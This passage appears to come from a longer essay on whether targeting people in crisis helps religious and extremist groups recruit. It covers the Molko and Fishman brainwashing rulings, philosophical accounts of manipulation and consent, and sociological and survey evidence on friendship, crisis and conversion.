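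This does little to help Singer's case, since she was the one making the claim. In February 1987 the American Psychological Association had also signed a brief in Molko's case which argued that scientists did not accept her theory. It withdrew the following month, but later said that it had done so for procedural reasons and had never rejected the brief as inaccurate.

### The court rulings

In Molko's case, the church argued that its earlier lie no longer mattered because Molko and Leal had learned its name before they formally joined. The two answered that by then indoctrination had left them unable to refuse. Experts disagreed about whether this could happen, so the Supreme Court of California held that a jury should hear the evidence, and did not itself decide whether brainwashing exists.

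The court reasoned that the constitution protects religious belief absolutely but religious conduct only in part, and that concealing a church's identity is conduct. A novice who enters a monastery knowingly submits to strong influence, whereas Molko and Leal said they had not. The judges considered requiring missionaries to obtain informed consent before trying to convert anyone, but rejected the proposal as a heavier burden on religion than liability for fraud. They noted that a political group using the same deception would face the same liability. However, they threw out Leal's false imprisonment claim because she had been free to walk away, and the threat of damnation that kept her there was protected religious speech.

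The case also concerned why people in distress join. The trial judge had found that Molko and Leal joined because the church satisfied their "personal concerns and anxieties", which sounds like a voluntary choice. The Supreme Court saw no conflict between this finding and their claim of deception. A group can amplify someone's worries and then offer to relieve them, and people whose needs it meets might still have refused to join had they known its name. Justice Carl Anderson disagreed in part, arguing in his separate opinion in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, the same case under the other plaintiff's name, that indoctrination without physical force is lawful and that courts may not review a conversion.

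Molko also sought the return of his $6,000, claiming undue influence. Under California law, this means using a person's trust, or authority over them, to gain an unfair advantage, so that the decision is not truly their own. The court sent this claim to trial as well. Molko's claim relied on the brainwashing theory, but undue influence can be proved without it. The doctrine also covers a nurse or an adviser who talks a dependent patient into a gift, and a judge can order the money returned without asking whether the giver's faith was real.

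The ruling did little for brainwashing as a claim in its own right, as a California appeal court soon showed. Robin George had argued that the Hare Krishnas brainwashed her and hid her from her parents. A jury awarded her $32.5 million, which the trial judge reduced to $9.7 million. The appeal court rejected the brainwashing claim. Under the Molko ruling, she needed to show that the Krishnas had physically restrained her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*.

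In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), the federal district court for Northern California considered whether a jury should hear expert testimony on the theory at all. Steven Fishman faced eleven counts of mail fraud over settlement money from shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and partly blamed influence techniques that he said the Church of Scientology had used on him. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe were ready to testify. The court admitted a scientific theory only if the relevant field generally accepted it. Judge Jensen excluded this one because he had received equal numbers of statements from reputable experts on each side, and neither the psychologists' nor the sociologists' association had endorsed it.

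Jensen borrowed an example from one of the briefs. Nearly everyone hands money to a mugger with a knife, so we can safely infer that the knife coerces them. When a harmless beggar asks, some people give and others don't, and scientists have no agreed way to tell whether any of those who gave lost their free will. Recruitment without force is more like the beggar's request. Jensen dated the rejection of Singer's report to October 1988, although the board's memo is from May 1987. The error doesn't affect his reasoning, which depended only on a lack of scientific consensus.

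The Molko and Fishman rulings are compatible. After them, someone whom a movement had tricked into joining could still sue over the deception. But, at least in federal court, they would struggle to get a judge to admit expert testimony that the movement had destroyed their ability to choose.

### What remains without brainwashing

Most of the critics' case does not depend on the theory of brainwashing. Lying about who is recruiting is wrong even if the recruit is clear-headed. Critics can also fairly object when a group makes it hard to leave, even if the member joined freely. The sociologist Stephen Kent regarded brainwashing as a way to retain members rather than recruit them.

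The Victorian committee similarly advised against using the word "cult" in law and focused on what groups do, whatever they believe. It wanted the state's law reform commission to review ways of making group-based coercion a crime, as Gladman (2026) reported in *RSA welcomes recommendations from parliamentary inquiry into coercive control in cults*. The proposal's future is uncertain. McIvor (2026), in *What Happens to the Cult Inquiry Now?*, noted that the committee ceased to exist with the November election, which the Liberals won.

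The claim that people in crisis cannot weigh an offer is much harder to defend. Bereaved people arrange funerals, sell houses and turn away salesmen. If the law treated them as incapable of deciding, they couldn't accept an invitation to a grief group either. A better version is that a crisis makes weighing an offer more difficult, and that a recruiter who knows this should not add to the difficulty by hiding facts or rushing the decision. Molko was rushed in this way after dinner, when the van was about to leave.

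Under California's law on emotional distress, one sign that conduct is outrageous enough for a lawsuit is that the defendant knew the other person was susceptible to injury through mental distress. A recruiter who had bought a record of someone's bereavement would find it hard to deny knowing this. But the knowledge alone would not be enough, because the recruiter would also have to use it in an outrageous way.

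### Three accounts of manipulation

Critics who give up the claim of brainwashing usually allege "manipulation" instead, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about online platforms in 2019, define it as hidden influence. People can inspect the reasons a persuader gives them and see the threat when someone coerces them. A manipulator covertly exploits a weak point in how someone decides, so the target doesn't know what is influencing them.

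But some manipulation is easy to see. A woman whose new friends remind her how many meals they have cooked for her may recognise the guilt trip and give in anyway. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden would exclude this case, which seems wrong.

Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, a desire without a good reason behind it, or an emotion out of proportion to its cause. The guilt trip fits this account because it tries to make the woman feel a debt far larger than some dinners could create. In his early work, Noggle judges these faults by the manipulator's own standards, so a preacher who sincerely believes that hell is near does not manipulate people by frightening them. Many critics of high-control groups would find that far too generous to fanatics.

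Recruitment in a crisis raises a more awkward objection. Grief is the right response to a death, so a recruiter who uses a widow's grief may not have induced a faulty mental state in her. On Noggle's account, that would not be manipulation.

Other philosophers look at exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. This covers a recruiter who turns up the week after a funeral, even one who is open and truthful. But surgeons, undertakers and divorce lawyers also earn a living from misfortune, and most of them don't exploit anyone, so the account needs a test of unfairness. Fisher raised this problem in his review of the draft by Singer's task force, asking, "Who's to say what constitutes exploitation?" One workable test is whether the recruiter uses the crisis to get the person to agree to something they would have refused on an ordinary day, given the same facts.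 This test is hard to apply because a grieving person may reasonably want things, such as company, that they would not want otherwise.

### Four kinds of consent

A recruit can consent to some parts of recruitment and not to others. Consent to the use of data means agreeing that someone may hold a fact about them, such as a death in the family, and use it to recruit them. Consent to contact means agreeing to hear from this organisation. Consent to persuasion means continuing to talk while knowing that the organisation hopes to change their convictions. Consent to joining means accepting membership with a fair idea of what it demands and a real chance to refuse.

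Molko agreed to dinner with people he took for social workers, and he signed a form with his address before he got into the van. He didn't knowingly agree to religious persuasion until the twelfth day. The church relied on his consent to joining, as though it covered everything that came before. Even that consent might not have been sound, because he had lived among members for over two months by the time he formally joined, in about April. His parents had visited and urged him to come home, but they saw him for only a few hours, always with members present.

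A failure to get consent at one stage doesn't necessarily invalidate a person's later choices. Suppose a data broker sells a widow's details without asking her, and a church uses them to write to her. She has a complaint against both. But if the church tells her openly who it is and what it wants, and she joins a year later, her conversion may be entirely her own choice.

In ordinary life, people seldom need consent to persuade someone, as when they argue about politics in a pub. Consent becomes important when the persuader hides their purpose, or when people have lowered their guard because they think they are getting something else, such as counselling.

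### Four cases

The table applies these kinds of consent to four invented cases. In the first two, a woman searches for help with grief and answers an advertisement. In the other two, a man receives an approach he did not ask for.

| Case | Use of data | Contact | Persuasion | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named church advertises grief support | Partial: she typed the search but may not know how advertisers use it | Yes, once she leaves her details | Yes, if the church says it hopes to win members | Yes |
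| The same advertisement hides the sponsor | Partial, as above | No: she agreed to hear from someone else | No | Only if she learns the name while leaving is still easy |
| A church's chatbot knows of his bereavement from bought data | No | No | Only if he knows who runs it and what it is for | Yes, if the church is open about membership |
| An extremist poses as his friend | None, unless he told the "friend" himself | No: he agreed to a friendship | No | Doubtful |

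Critics have little to object to in the named church's advertisement. The woman can see who is making the offer and look the church up, and she can probably guess that her search prompted the advertisement. An invitation not to grieve alone doesn't mislead her, although a promise that faith will end the pain might. Exploitation becomes a concern if she has to join the church to receive counselling. A church that hopes to turn enquirers into members, as Concord does, should also tell them so.

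If the advertisement hides the church's name, it is wrong on all three accounts. The woman doesn't know who is influencing her, she has a false belief about who is helping, and the church has used her need to get a reply she might have refused to give if she had known who was asking. The recruiter's sincerity is no excuse even on Noggle's early account, because the recruiter knows that her belief is false. Molko and Leal described a similar practice in the Unification Church, called "Heavenly Deception", of lying to people so that they could hear Moon's teachings. The timing of disclosure matters because a woman who sees the church's name before typing anything has lost only a few seconds, while one who learns it after three meetings may have to give up new friends to act on it.

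The chatbot is the hardest case. Suppose the church names itself and everything in the messages is true and kind. The man's grief is a fitting emotion, and his only false belief may be that the timing was a coincidence. If the chatbot opens by asking whether he has lost someone recently, the church is deliberately encouraging even that small mistake. Noggle's account therefore supports only a weak objection, but on the hidden-influence account this is clearly manipulation. Whether it is exploitation depends on what the church later asks for.

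The church could have the chatbot begin by disclosing that the church had bought the information. Most recipients would probably end the conversation there, which suggests that the approach depends heavily on their not knowing. The disclosure would also come too late for them to consent to the use of the data. Gloo, by contrast, banned senders from mentioning how they had selected people.

A defender might answer that a neighbour who reads a death notice and brings the widower soup is also acting on something nobody told her personally. But families publish death notices partly so that neighbours can respond, and the widower knows how she found out. A chatbot that learns of the death from him is more like the neighbour, although experiments with AI assistants suggest that disclosing distress to them also carries risks.

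An extremist who poses as a friend is manipulating the recruit on every account of manipulation, and the recruit has not knowingly agreed to the contact or the persuasion. Whether he knowingly agrees to join is less clear. By the end he may know exactly what the group is and want to take part in its violence. The deceit at the beginning wouldn't obviously excuse him, because a person can be a victim of manipulation and still be responsible for much of what he does afterwards. Fishman hoped that evidence of Scientology's influence would help to excuse his frauds, but the judge kept the theory from the jury.

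If the extremist had been honest from the start, all four kinds of consent might have been valid. Recruiting the man for violence would still be wrong, because the people the group plans to hurt have not consented.

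## The view that people join through friends, so targeting adds little

Many sociologists regard friendship with a member as the most important part of recruitment, and an extremist who poses as a friend is imitating it. In their studies of new religions, people who joined had usually come to like someone in the group first, often someone they had known for years. If this is how people join, a movement gains little by learning which strangers have just lost a job or a parent.

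The research behind this view began with a model in which people needed both a crisis and a friendship to join. Later researchers confirmed that friendship was important but came to doubt that a crisis was.

### Seven conditions for conversion

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, tried to explain how people came to join a small religious group on the American West Coast. They gave the group a false name, but it was the early Unification Church, well over a decade before its members met David Molko at a bus stop. It expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. By the middle of 1963 it had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark concluded that a person became a fully active member only under seven conditions:

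1. **Tension.** The person feels a lasting and painful gap between their life and the life they want.
2. **A religious outlook.** They look to religion to solve their problems, and not to politics or psychiatry.
3. **Seeking.** They come to think of themselves as searching for a religious answer.
4. **A turning point.** They meet the group when old commitments are ending or failing.
5. **An affective bond.** They form a tie with at least one member, or already have one.
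6. **Weak outside ties.** They have no close attachments outside the group, or those attachments lose their hold.
7. **Intensive interaction.** They spend a great deal of time with members, which turns someone who merely professes belief into someone who works for the group.

The first three conditions describe what a person is like before meeting the group, and the other four describe what happens around the time they meet it. Lofland and Stark compared the process to a funnel. The group hoped to convert all of America, so everyone in the country started at the top, and each condition removed people until only a handful remained.

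They had full information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 fitted the model. But they had worked out the model's conditions from the same converts, so this is weaker evidence than a fit with new converts would be. They thought the model might help to explain conversion to other obscure and unpopular groups, but left open whether it covered a move between widely held beliefs. Most of the churches that now buy data are conventional, so the model might not fit them even if it described the early Unification Church perfectly.

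The life stories in Lofland and Stark's article can support either side of the argument about targeting. One man, whom they call Merwin, bought a large house to turn into student lodgings. The city condemned it, and he filed for bankruptcy and went back to his cottage in Elm Knoll, a settlement of half a dozen houses. His bankruptcy is the kind of crisis a marketer would look for, but his wife and two of their neighbours in Elm Knoll also joined, which fits the view that people join through friends.

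### A test on American Buddhists

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan. David Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert, attending meetings about three nights a week. He and Cynthia Phillips also took a random sample of 504 testimonies that members had published in the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974. Of these, 330 had enough information about how people had joined and what was happening in their lives.

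| What the testimony mentioned | Share of the 330 |
|---|---|
| A friend brought them in | 58% |
| A relative brought them in | 24% |
| Someone outside these networks brought them in | 18% |
| Unemployment or a lost job | 16% |
| Divorce or separation | 14% |
| Military service or the draft | 12% |
| Dropping out of school | 11% |
| Time in an institution | 10% |
| A close encounter with death, or attempted or contemplated suicide | 9% to 10% |
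| No possible turning point | 28% |

Of the converts, 82% had joined through friends or relatives, and 72% had been through something that might count as a turning point. On these figures, personal ties and crisis look almost equally important. Snow and Phillips nevertheless accepted personal ties as a cause of conversion while rejecting crisis as a necessary condition for it.

They rejected it mainly because of how converts talk about the past. Many members said they had not known they had problems until they joined. One man recalled that he used to think he was "pretty cool" and learned only after he had been chanting for a while that he had been a "total loser". Snow and Phillips argue that conversion gives people a new way of interpreting their lives, which they then apply to the past. A convert's account of a troubled past can therefore be sincere and still be a product of the conversion.

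Members used "turning point" for moments inside the movement and seldom for a divorce or a lost job. A nurse who had already belonged for some time used it for a convention in San Diego, after which she felt confident at work. A young shop worker felt reborn when the movement's leader, Daisaku Ikeda, waved in her direction. In both cases the moment that felt decisive came after recruitment, too late for a recruiter to use.

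Snow and Machalek (1983) went further in *The Convert as a Social Type*, arguing that converts are distinguished by how they talk. The movement used its newspaper partly to attract recruits, so one would also expect the testimonies in it to describe a bad past followed by a good present. Barker adds in her 1986 review of the research that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time, and the testimonies in the sample came from people who had belonged for an average of 20 months.

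Reinterpretation explains some of the reported troubles much better than others. In the full sample, 69% of members mentioned a spiritual problem such as meaninglessness or a lack of direction, and some of them plausibly came to see this as a problem only after joining. Members who mentioned a divorce had presumably been through one, though it may have had nothing to do with their joining.

### Why the lack of a control group matters

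To answer that, a researcher needs to know how many people who did not join had been through the same things. Neither Snow and Phillips nor Lofland and Stark had such a control group, so 72% could be high or ordinary.

If 30% of similar Americans had recently been through an event on the list, a person at a turning point was about six times as likely to join as a person who was not. But if 70% had, a turning point made almost no difference. The higher figure is conceivable because the members were mostly describing the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the draft alone disrupted many young men's lives.

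Snow and Phillips looked for a rough substitute in national surveys. In 1957, University of Michigan researchers found that 41% of American adults had experienced problems in their marriage, 75% had experienced problems raising their children, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Nichiren Shoshu members reported about three problems each, which doesn't seem extraordinary by comparison. Lofland and Stark had already argued that converts had the same kinds of problems as other people but felt them more acutely and for longer. Snow and Phillips said that Lofland and Stark offered no evidence for this.

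In 1977 the sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholic Pentecostals, who worship more ecstatically than most Catholics, with people outside the movement, a control group that the other studies lacked. As Snow and Phillips report, he found that stress, "at least as measured here, is insufficient to account" for conversion, and that religious upbringing did not explain it either. His result counts against the idea that stress alone makes people convert. It is weaker evidence against the claim that stress raises the chances somewhat, and such an increase would be enough for a seller of targeted advertising.

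Another comparison had a different result. Ullman (1979), in *Change of Mind or Heart?*, found that converts reported a more stressful childhood and adolescence than non-converts did. They were especially likely to have had an absent father or one they were in conflict with. The control group does not fully solve the problem of memory, because only the converts had learned a new way to interpret their lives. Still, people are less likely to misremember whether their father was there than how unhappy they felt. Even if Ullman is right, a difficult childhood is not a recent crisis, so her result is no reason for a recruiter to approach someone this month instead of next year.

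Barker reviewed the related idea that people who join new religions are abnormally weak or inadequate. Psychological tests comparing them with the general population gave the idea little support. Only studies that measure people before a crisis and then follow them can avoid relying on converts' memories.

### Why friendship survived the tests

The evidence on friendship has fewer of these problems. New beliefs may change how someone remembers their mood, but probably not their memory of who took them to the first meeting. Snow could also check for himself how people had joined the local group he attended. Of its 15 most active members, ten had come in through friends or acquaintances, three through a spouse or another relative, and two through strangers. Lofland and Stark had seen the same pattern in the early Unification Church. Once its founder in America had won her first convert, nearly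 everyone else came through existing friendships.

Snow and Phillips argue that friends make such a difference because they can explain an unfamiliar group, make its claims more credible, and make it harder to dismiss those claims without considering them.

The friend's work then continues for months. Each new member of Nichiren Shoshu had a "junior group leader", usually the person who had recruited them. The leader telephoned, answered questions, visited them at home to help with the chanting, and coaxed them to the local group's meetings, which were held four evenings a week. Members believed that a newcomer who lost touch with their leader was likely to drift away. Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion to any group is highly improbable without personal ties and intensive contact with members.

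Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including the original one. These were the only studies they knew of with enough information on all seven conditions, and the groups ranged from the Mormons and the Hare Krishnas to believers in flying saucers. Only the affective bond and intensive interaction seemed indispensable. The other conditions either appeared in only some kinds of group or were too badly defined to test. Greil and Rudy recommended no longer looking for one sequence of steps that every convert goes through.

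They acknowledged weaknesses in their comparison. Each researcher had defined the conditions differently, and they often had to take a researcher's word that a group fitted the model. They also had to treat each group as a single case, although its members could have joined for different reasons. In a study of Crusade House, a Christian house, for example, only about half of the converts had changed their behaviour drastically.

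The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society agrees that the model's most serious problems are in the conditions that are supposed to exist before a person meets the group. Lofland later revised the model himself and by 1978 was calling the turning point "troublesome".

The flying saucer group is hard to reconcile with the view that people join through friends. Robert Balch and David Taylor found that its recruits almost never formed close ties with members before joining and got little support from them afterwards. Snow and Phillips reply that these recruits were not really converts, because they were long-time spiritual seekers who already believed most of what the group taught and saw joining as the next stage of their search.

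This reply may be right about the recruits, but it preserves the rule by narrowing what counts as conversion. Snow and Machalek likewise warn against equating conversion with membership. A movement that wants members may not care about the difference, and the flying saucer group got its members without befriending them first. An invitation from a stranger may be enough for people who already share a movement's beliefs. If so, a movement might do better to look for them than for people in crisis.

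Whether people join through friends and family also depends on the kind of group. Lofland and Stark thought that a convert needed weak ties to the outside world, but members of Nichiren Shoshu stayed close to their families and colleagues and tried to recruit them. Snow and Phillips attributed the difference to how the groups lived and how the public saw them. Early Unification converts typically lived together in a group that outsiders thought peculiar, while Nichiren Shoshu members lived at home and worked hard to seem respectable. The finding that people join through friends and family is therefore probably most reliable for ordinary congregations and parties. People who join a group that demands a break with family are less likely to have heard about it from a relative.

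### Barker's workshop figures

Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church in Britain is better evidence about strangers, because the church's members spent long hours approaching people in public places. She worked from a full list of British members, interviewed a random sample of them for at least eight hours each, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups. BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, notes that her surveys included people who attended or applied to attend the church's workshops.

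Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, describes tracking more than a thousand people who had agreed to go to a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. She found that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, got very similar results at about the same time from 104 potential recruits in the United States.

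A more detailed version of these figures circulates, in which 8% joined for more than a week and slightly less than 4% were still members two years later. Barker's 2011 article doesn't give the two-year figure, but it fits her account that a tenth joined and most of them left within two years, which would leave fewer than about 5%.

The turnover kept the church small. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners contacted the station. One, the chair of an anti-cult group, said he knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker answered that hundreds could well have joined without the membership growing, because so many had left. Barker (2018) adds in *The Unification Church* that people were more likely to count the converts than the defectors.

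Michael Langone, a psychologist who surveyed former members of many groups, considers 4% high. He compares it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience come forward at the end. Those people go back to their jobs and families, whereas the Unification recruits became full-time missionaries.

Langone is right that the commitment was far greater, but the two audiences also differed. A person can go to a rally out of curiosity. Someone who agrees to stay at a religious workshop has already shown much more interest, or has found it hard to say no, so we would expect a larger share of workshop guests to join. It would be fairer to compare the rally audience with the people members approached in the street, nearly all of whom must have walked on.

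The workshop figures also limit what the sceptics can claim. Guests spent days with friendly members, so they had the intensive contact that Snow and Phillips consider essential, yet nine in ten went home without joining. Friendly contact may be necessary for conversion, but it clearly isn't enough, so something else must distinguish the few who join. Barker argues that the church offered them something they felt, or "could be easily led to feel", was missing from their lives. This differed from person to person, and she thinks critics have overlooked how many were drawn by the religious teaching itself. Such a need could be absent from someone's spending or travel records, and a movement might even create it during the workshop.

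### General and targeted advertisements

Evidence from advertising would be more direct, but the best-known example is a single remark. According to Fox Business, Sam Neves, the Seventh-day Adventist official, told reporters that his church had received more responses from general advertisements than from trying to target specific groups. He had no obvious motive to play down the results of targeting, because his church had designed advertisements for people in distress, such as hospital patients.

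Neves gave no numbers, so the remark can mean several things. Suppose a church shows a general advertisement to 100,000 people and 0.5% respond, or 500 people. It shows another to 5,000 hospital patients and 2% respond, or 100 people. The patients were four times as likely to respond, but the general advertisement drew five times as many responses. To judge the two approaches, we would need to know how many people saw each advertisement and what each response cost.

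The advertisements may also have differed in their wording, so a poor result for the targeted ones could mean only that hospital patients disliked the text. The platform's software may have shown even the general advertisement mostly to unhappy people. Neves also counted responses, not new members. His remark is a reason to doubt marketers such as Jason Ake, who say that people in crisis respond best, but Ake gave no figures either. Randomised advertising experiments are much better evidence than either man's impression.

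### When strangers were expensive to reach

Most of the sociologists' evidence comes from the 1960s and 1970s, when a movement that wanted to meet strangers had to send someone out to find them. The Spectator (1981) quoted a young Finnish woman who had moved to London to work at Selfridges, a department store. A few weeks after she arrived, another Finn stopped her in the street, said she had recognised her as Finnish by her nose, and handed her a leaflet about the Unification Church. The young woman joined almost at once. The recruiter had found a lonely newcomer and a reason to talk to her, but she had to be on the same street to do it.

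The share of members who join through friends depends partly on how many strangers a movement can reach. In an invented example, a group's members invite 300 friends, of whom 5% join, and stop 1,000 strangers in the street, of whom 0.3% join. The group gains 15 friends and three strangers, so 83% of its recruits come through friends, almost exactly the figure for Nichiren Shoshu. If the group also buys an advertisement that reaches 100,000 people, and one in 5,000 of them joins, it gains another 20 recruits and the share who came through friends falls to 39%. An invited friend is still 250 times as likely to join as someone who sees the advertisement.

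Lofland and Stark allowed for the friendship to form after the first meeting rather than before it, and Snow and Phillips thought this was what happened to the 18% of Nichiren Shoshu members who had not joined through a friend or relative. Churches that work with Gloo follow the same order. An advertisement reaches a stranger searching about grief, and a church member then befriends them through a phone call, a conversation and sometimes a ride to church.

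Befriending people still takes a lot of members' time. Somebody has to telephone the 20 new recruits, visit them and sit with them at meetings, and do the same for many others who will never join. A small group would soon run out of members with free evenings, so reaching another 100,000 people would not help it.

This shortage of time could make targeting more valuable than the sceptics suppose. The Unification Church housed, fed and lectured ten guests for every one who joined, and half or more of those who joined soon left. If a movement could use data to predict which guests were likely to stay, its members could spend their time with those people. This would work only if a crisis makes people more likely to join and software can detect one, and the research on friendship settles neither question. A movement would need to ration its members' time less if a chatbot could do some of the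 befriending.

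## Whether a personal crisis makes people more likely to join

Prospective studies question people before a crisis and again afterwards, so they don't depend on the hindsight that Snow and Phillips found in converts' stories. They are rare because researchers can't predict when a disaster will happen. The best one uses two rounds of a national survey in New Zealand, one before an earthquake and one after.

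### The Christchurch earthquake

The earthquake of 22 February 2011 killed 185 people in Christchurch and ruined about a third of the city's buildings. Researchers had surveyed people across New Zealand in late 2009, and they surveyed the same people again in late 2011. *Faith after an Earthquake* (Sibley and Bulbulia, 2012) compared 3,745 respondents' answers to a yes-or-no question about whether they identified with a religion or spiritual group. It counted anyone who went from no to yes as a convert.

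Converts made up 8.6% of the sample in Canterbury, the region around Christchurch, and 5.3% elsewhere. But these percentages include people who were already religious in 2009 and so could not convert. Without them, the comparison looks like this:

| | Canterbury | Rest of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Not religious in 2009 | 297 | 1,736 |
| Of these, religious in 2011 | 43 | 171 |
| Share who converted | 14.5% | 9.9% |

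Non-religious people in Canterbury were therefore about one and a half times as likely to take up a religion as those in the rest of the country. At the rate elsewhere, about 29 of them would have converted, so Canterbury had about 14 extra converts. The 254 who did not convert remained non-religious through the country's deadliest natural disaster in eighty years. Because these counts are small, the true gap in conversion rates between the regions could plausibly be anywhere from under one percentage point to about nine.

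Sibley and Bulbulia sorted people by where they had lived in 2009, so this comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how much they suffered. They also compared people who said in 2011 that the earthquakes had affected them personally with people who said they hadn't. Among those not religious in 2009, 13.1% of the affected group converted, compared with 9.7% of the unaffected group. If personal suffering drives conversion, we might expect this gap to be wider than the first, but it is slightly narrower. The difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance, though, and some people far from Christchurch may have said they were affected because they had a relative there.

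These converts changed their answer on a form, but nobody recorded whether they went to a service, gave money or joined anything. Some may have gone back to calling themselves Anglican after years of not doing so. The religious people in the sample were overwhelmingly Christian, and most named a large church or simply said they were Christian. Only 14 were Jehovah's Witnesses. In the rest of the country, where there had been no earthquake, one non-religious person in ten also switched to yes within two years, so people seem to change this answer fairly easily.

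Only 16.6% of the people invited in 2009 took part, and 40% of those had dropped out by 2011. People who had lost their homes may have been less likely to respond, so the sample may also underrepresent them.

Taking up religion brought no measured gain in health. When asked to rate their satisfaction with their health from 0 to 10, converts affected by the earthquake did not reliably improve compared with other converts. Believers in the stricken region who lost their faith rated their health lower afterwards, but those who lost it elsewhere did not. This may simply be because the people who suffered most lost both their faith and their health. A single question about health would also miss much of what churches say they offer, such as company.

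### Other studies that followed people over time

A Chinese study suggests that distress doesn't make people more likely to convert to Christianity. Dolan (2018), in *Christian conversion linked to changes in psychological symptoms and personal values*, reports that C. Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues followed 711 people from 2009 to 2012. At the start, 455 of them were not Christians, and 46 of these had converted by the end. Hui's team found no evidence that psychological symptoms predicted who would convert, and personality and values didn't predict it either. The converts' anxiety and stress fell over the three years.

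If that fall is typical, a convert who says "I was more anxious before I found God" may be remembering correctly, even if he was no more anxious at the time than people who never converted.

The Chinese result is a limited test of crisis because it is based on symptoms rather than events. Someone could feel well in 2009, lose a parent in 2010 and convert in 2011. With only 46 converts, Hui's team could also easily have missed a modest difference. Their result makes it unlikely that most converts were in acute distress at the outset, but it is compatible with an effect as small as the one in Christchurch.

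Albrecht and Cornwall (1989) found in *Life Events and Religious Change* that people generally rated their religious beliefs and their church as less important after negative events and more important after positive ones. The pattern held for illness or injury, divorce and the death of a loved one. A divorced man may want to avoid seeing his former wife at church, for example, and a bereaved woman may be angry with God.

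These ratings concern a religion people already had, so they are better evidence about staying than about joining. A person whose tie to one church weakens could conceivably become more open to another. Still, suffering generally made people in this study less interested in religion, which is evidence against a church's assumption that it makes them more interested.

After the evidence on the earthquake, the best evidence is on illness. *Does a cancer diagnosis influence religiosity?* (McFarland, Pudrovska and colleagues, 2013) used two rounds of an American survey of 3,443 people, about ten years apart. Between the rounds, 268 of them developed cancer. The survey asked how often people sought comfort through religious or spiritual means when they had problems, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The new patients' average score rose by about 0.15 points relative to everyone else's, equivalent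 to about one in seven of them moving up a step. Their answers to a second question, about consulting their beliefs when making everyday decisions, did not change.

McFarland and colleagues mention earlier studies of convenience samples in which roughly half the patients said that cancer had made them more religious. The samples and questions differ, but the contrast with a rise of 0.15 points is a good reason to distrust what people report afterwards.

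The increase was larger in people who got cancer young. McFarland and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis at 40 is more of a shock than one at 70 and interferes more with work and raising children. They could not separate mild cancers from dangerous ones, so the average may understate the change in people who were most afraid of dying. People may also have sought comfort by praying or meditating alone, which would not bring them closer to a congregation.

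### What people say changed their faith

The remaining evidence on religion comes from people's own accounts of how they changed, which add detail that the prospective studies lack.

*Turning toward or away from God* (Leonhardt, Fahmi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of Americans from late May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Among 685 people with a religion, 34.5% said their devotion had increased, 12.9% said it had decreased, and the rest reported no change. Both groups whose devotion had changed felt more stress from the pandemic and more threatened financially than the unchanged group. So stress seems to go with religious change in either direction. Before the pandemic, the people whose devotion increased had already been praying and reading scripture more often than the unchanged group.

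People with no religion are the more relevant group for a movement seeking outsiders, and only about 6% of them reported an increase in devotion, while 3% reported a decrease. The pandemic seems mostly to have deepened faith that people already had.

Smith (2005), in *Spiritual and Religious Transformations in America*, analysed a 2004 survey in which 1,328 adults answered questions about religious turning points. Half had experienced a religious or spiritual change. Of these, 47% mentioned a personal problem when interviewers asked what had led to the change: 28% mentioned illness, accidents or deaths, and 19% mentioned other troubles such as divorce, debt, crime or addiction. Very few mentioned depression or despair.

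Half also mentioned a religious activity, usually an ordinary one such as a service or prayer meeting. About a third of the people who named a problem also named a religious activity, which fits the idea that trouble matters most when someone is already in contact with a church. Only about 10% of those who had changed said they had switched religion because of the experience. The 28% figure has no comparison group, and neither do the Nichiren Shoshu testimonies.

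### Crisis in theories of radicalisation

Scholars of extremism describe similar turning points. The political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz, who studied the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun, wrote of a "cognitive opening", in which a crisis shakes a person's confidence in their beliefs and makes them willing to consider others. The crisis might be a lost job, a death in the family or an experience of racism, and activists can also try to provoke one through argument.

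The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues emphasise humiliation and failure. They argue that people need to feel that they matter, and that someone who loses this feeling will search for a way to restore it. Violence becomes attractive to that person if an ideology presents it as heroic and the people around them agree. On this theory, if two people suffered the same loss, only the one with extremist friends would be in much danger of turning to violence.

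Researchers have tested Kruglanski's theory many times, with mixed results. *Significance Quest*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that extremism was strongly linked to actively searching for significance, but only weakly linked to the need for significance that is supposed to start the search. By contrast, *The underlying mechanism behind quest for significance* (Firdiani, Milla and Hudiyana, 2025), a review of 24 articles, concluded that a loss of significance consistently sets off the search and predicts violent extremism. Recruiters who target people in crisis are looking for this loss, and the two reviews disagree about its role.

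### How crisis compares with peers and attitudes

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from democratic countries. It distinguished radical attitudes, meaning support for political violence, from radical behaviour, meaning involvement in it. The table gives some of the correlations, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

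| Factor | Radical attitudes | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.00 | no estimate |
| Life events | 0.02 | no estimate |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Personal strain, such as losing a parent or a trauma | 0.13 | no estimate |
| Feeling discriminated against | 0.15 | no estimate |
| Having few social contacts | 0.16 | no estimate |
| Believing one's group is worse off than others | 0.16 | no estimate |
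| Peers involved in deviance or extremism | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Finding justifications for wrongdoing | 0.32 | no estimate |
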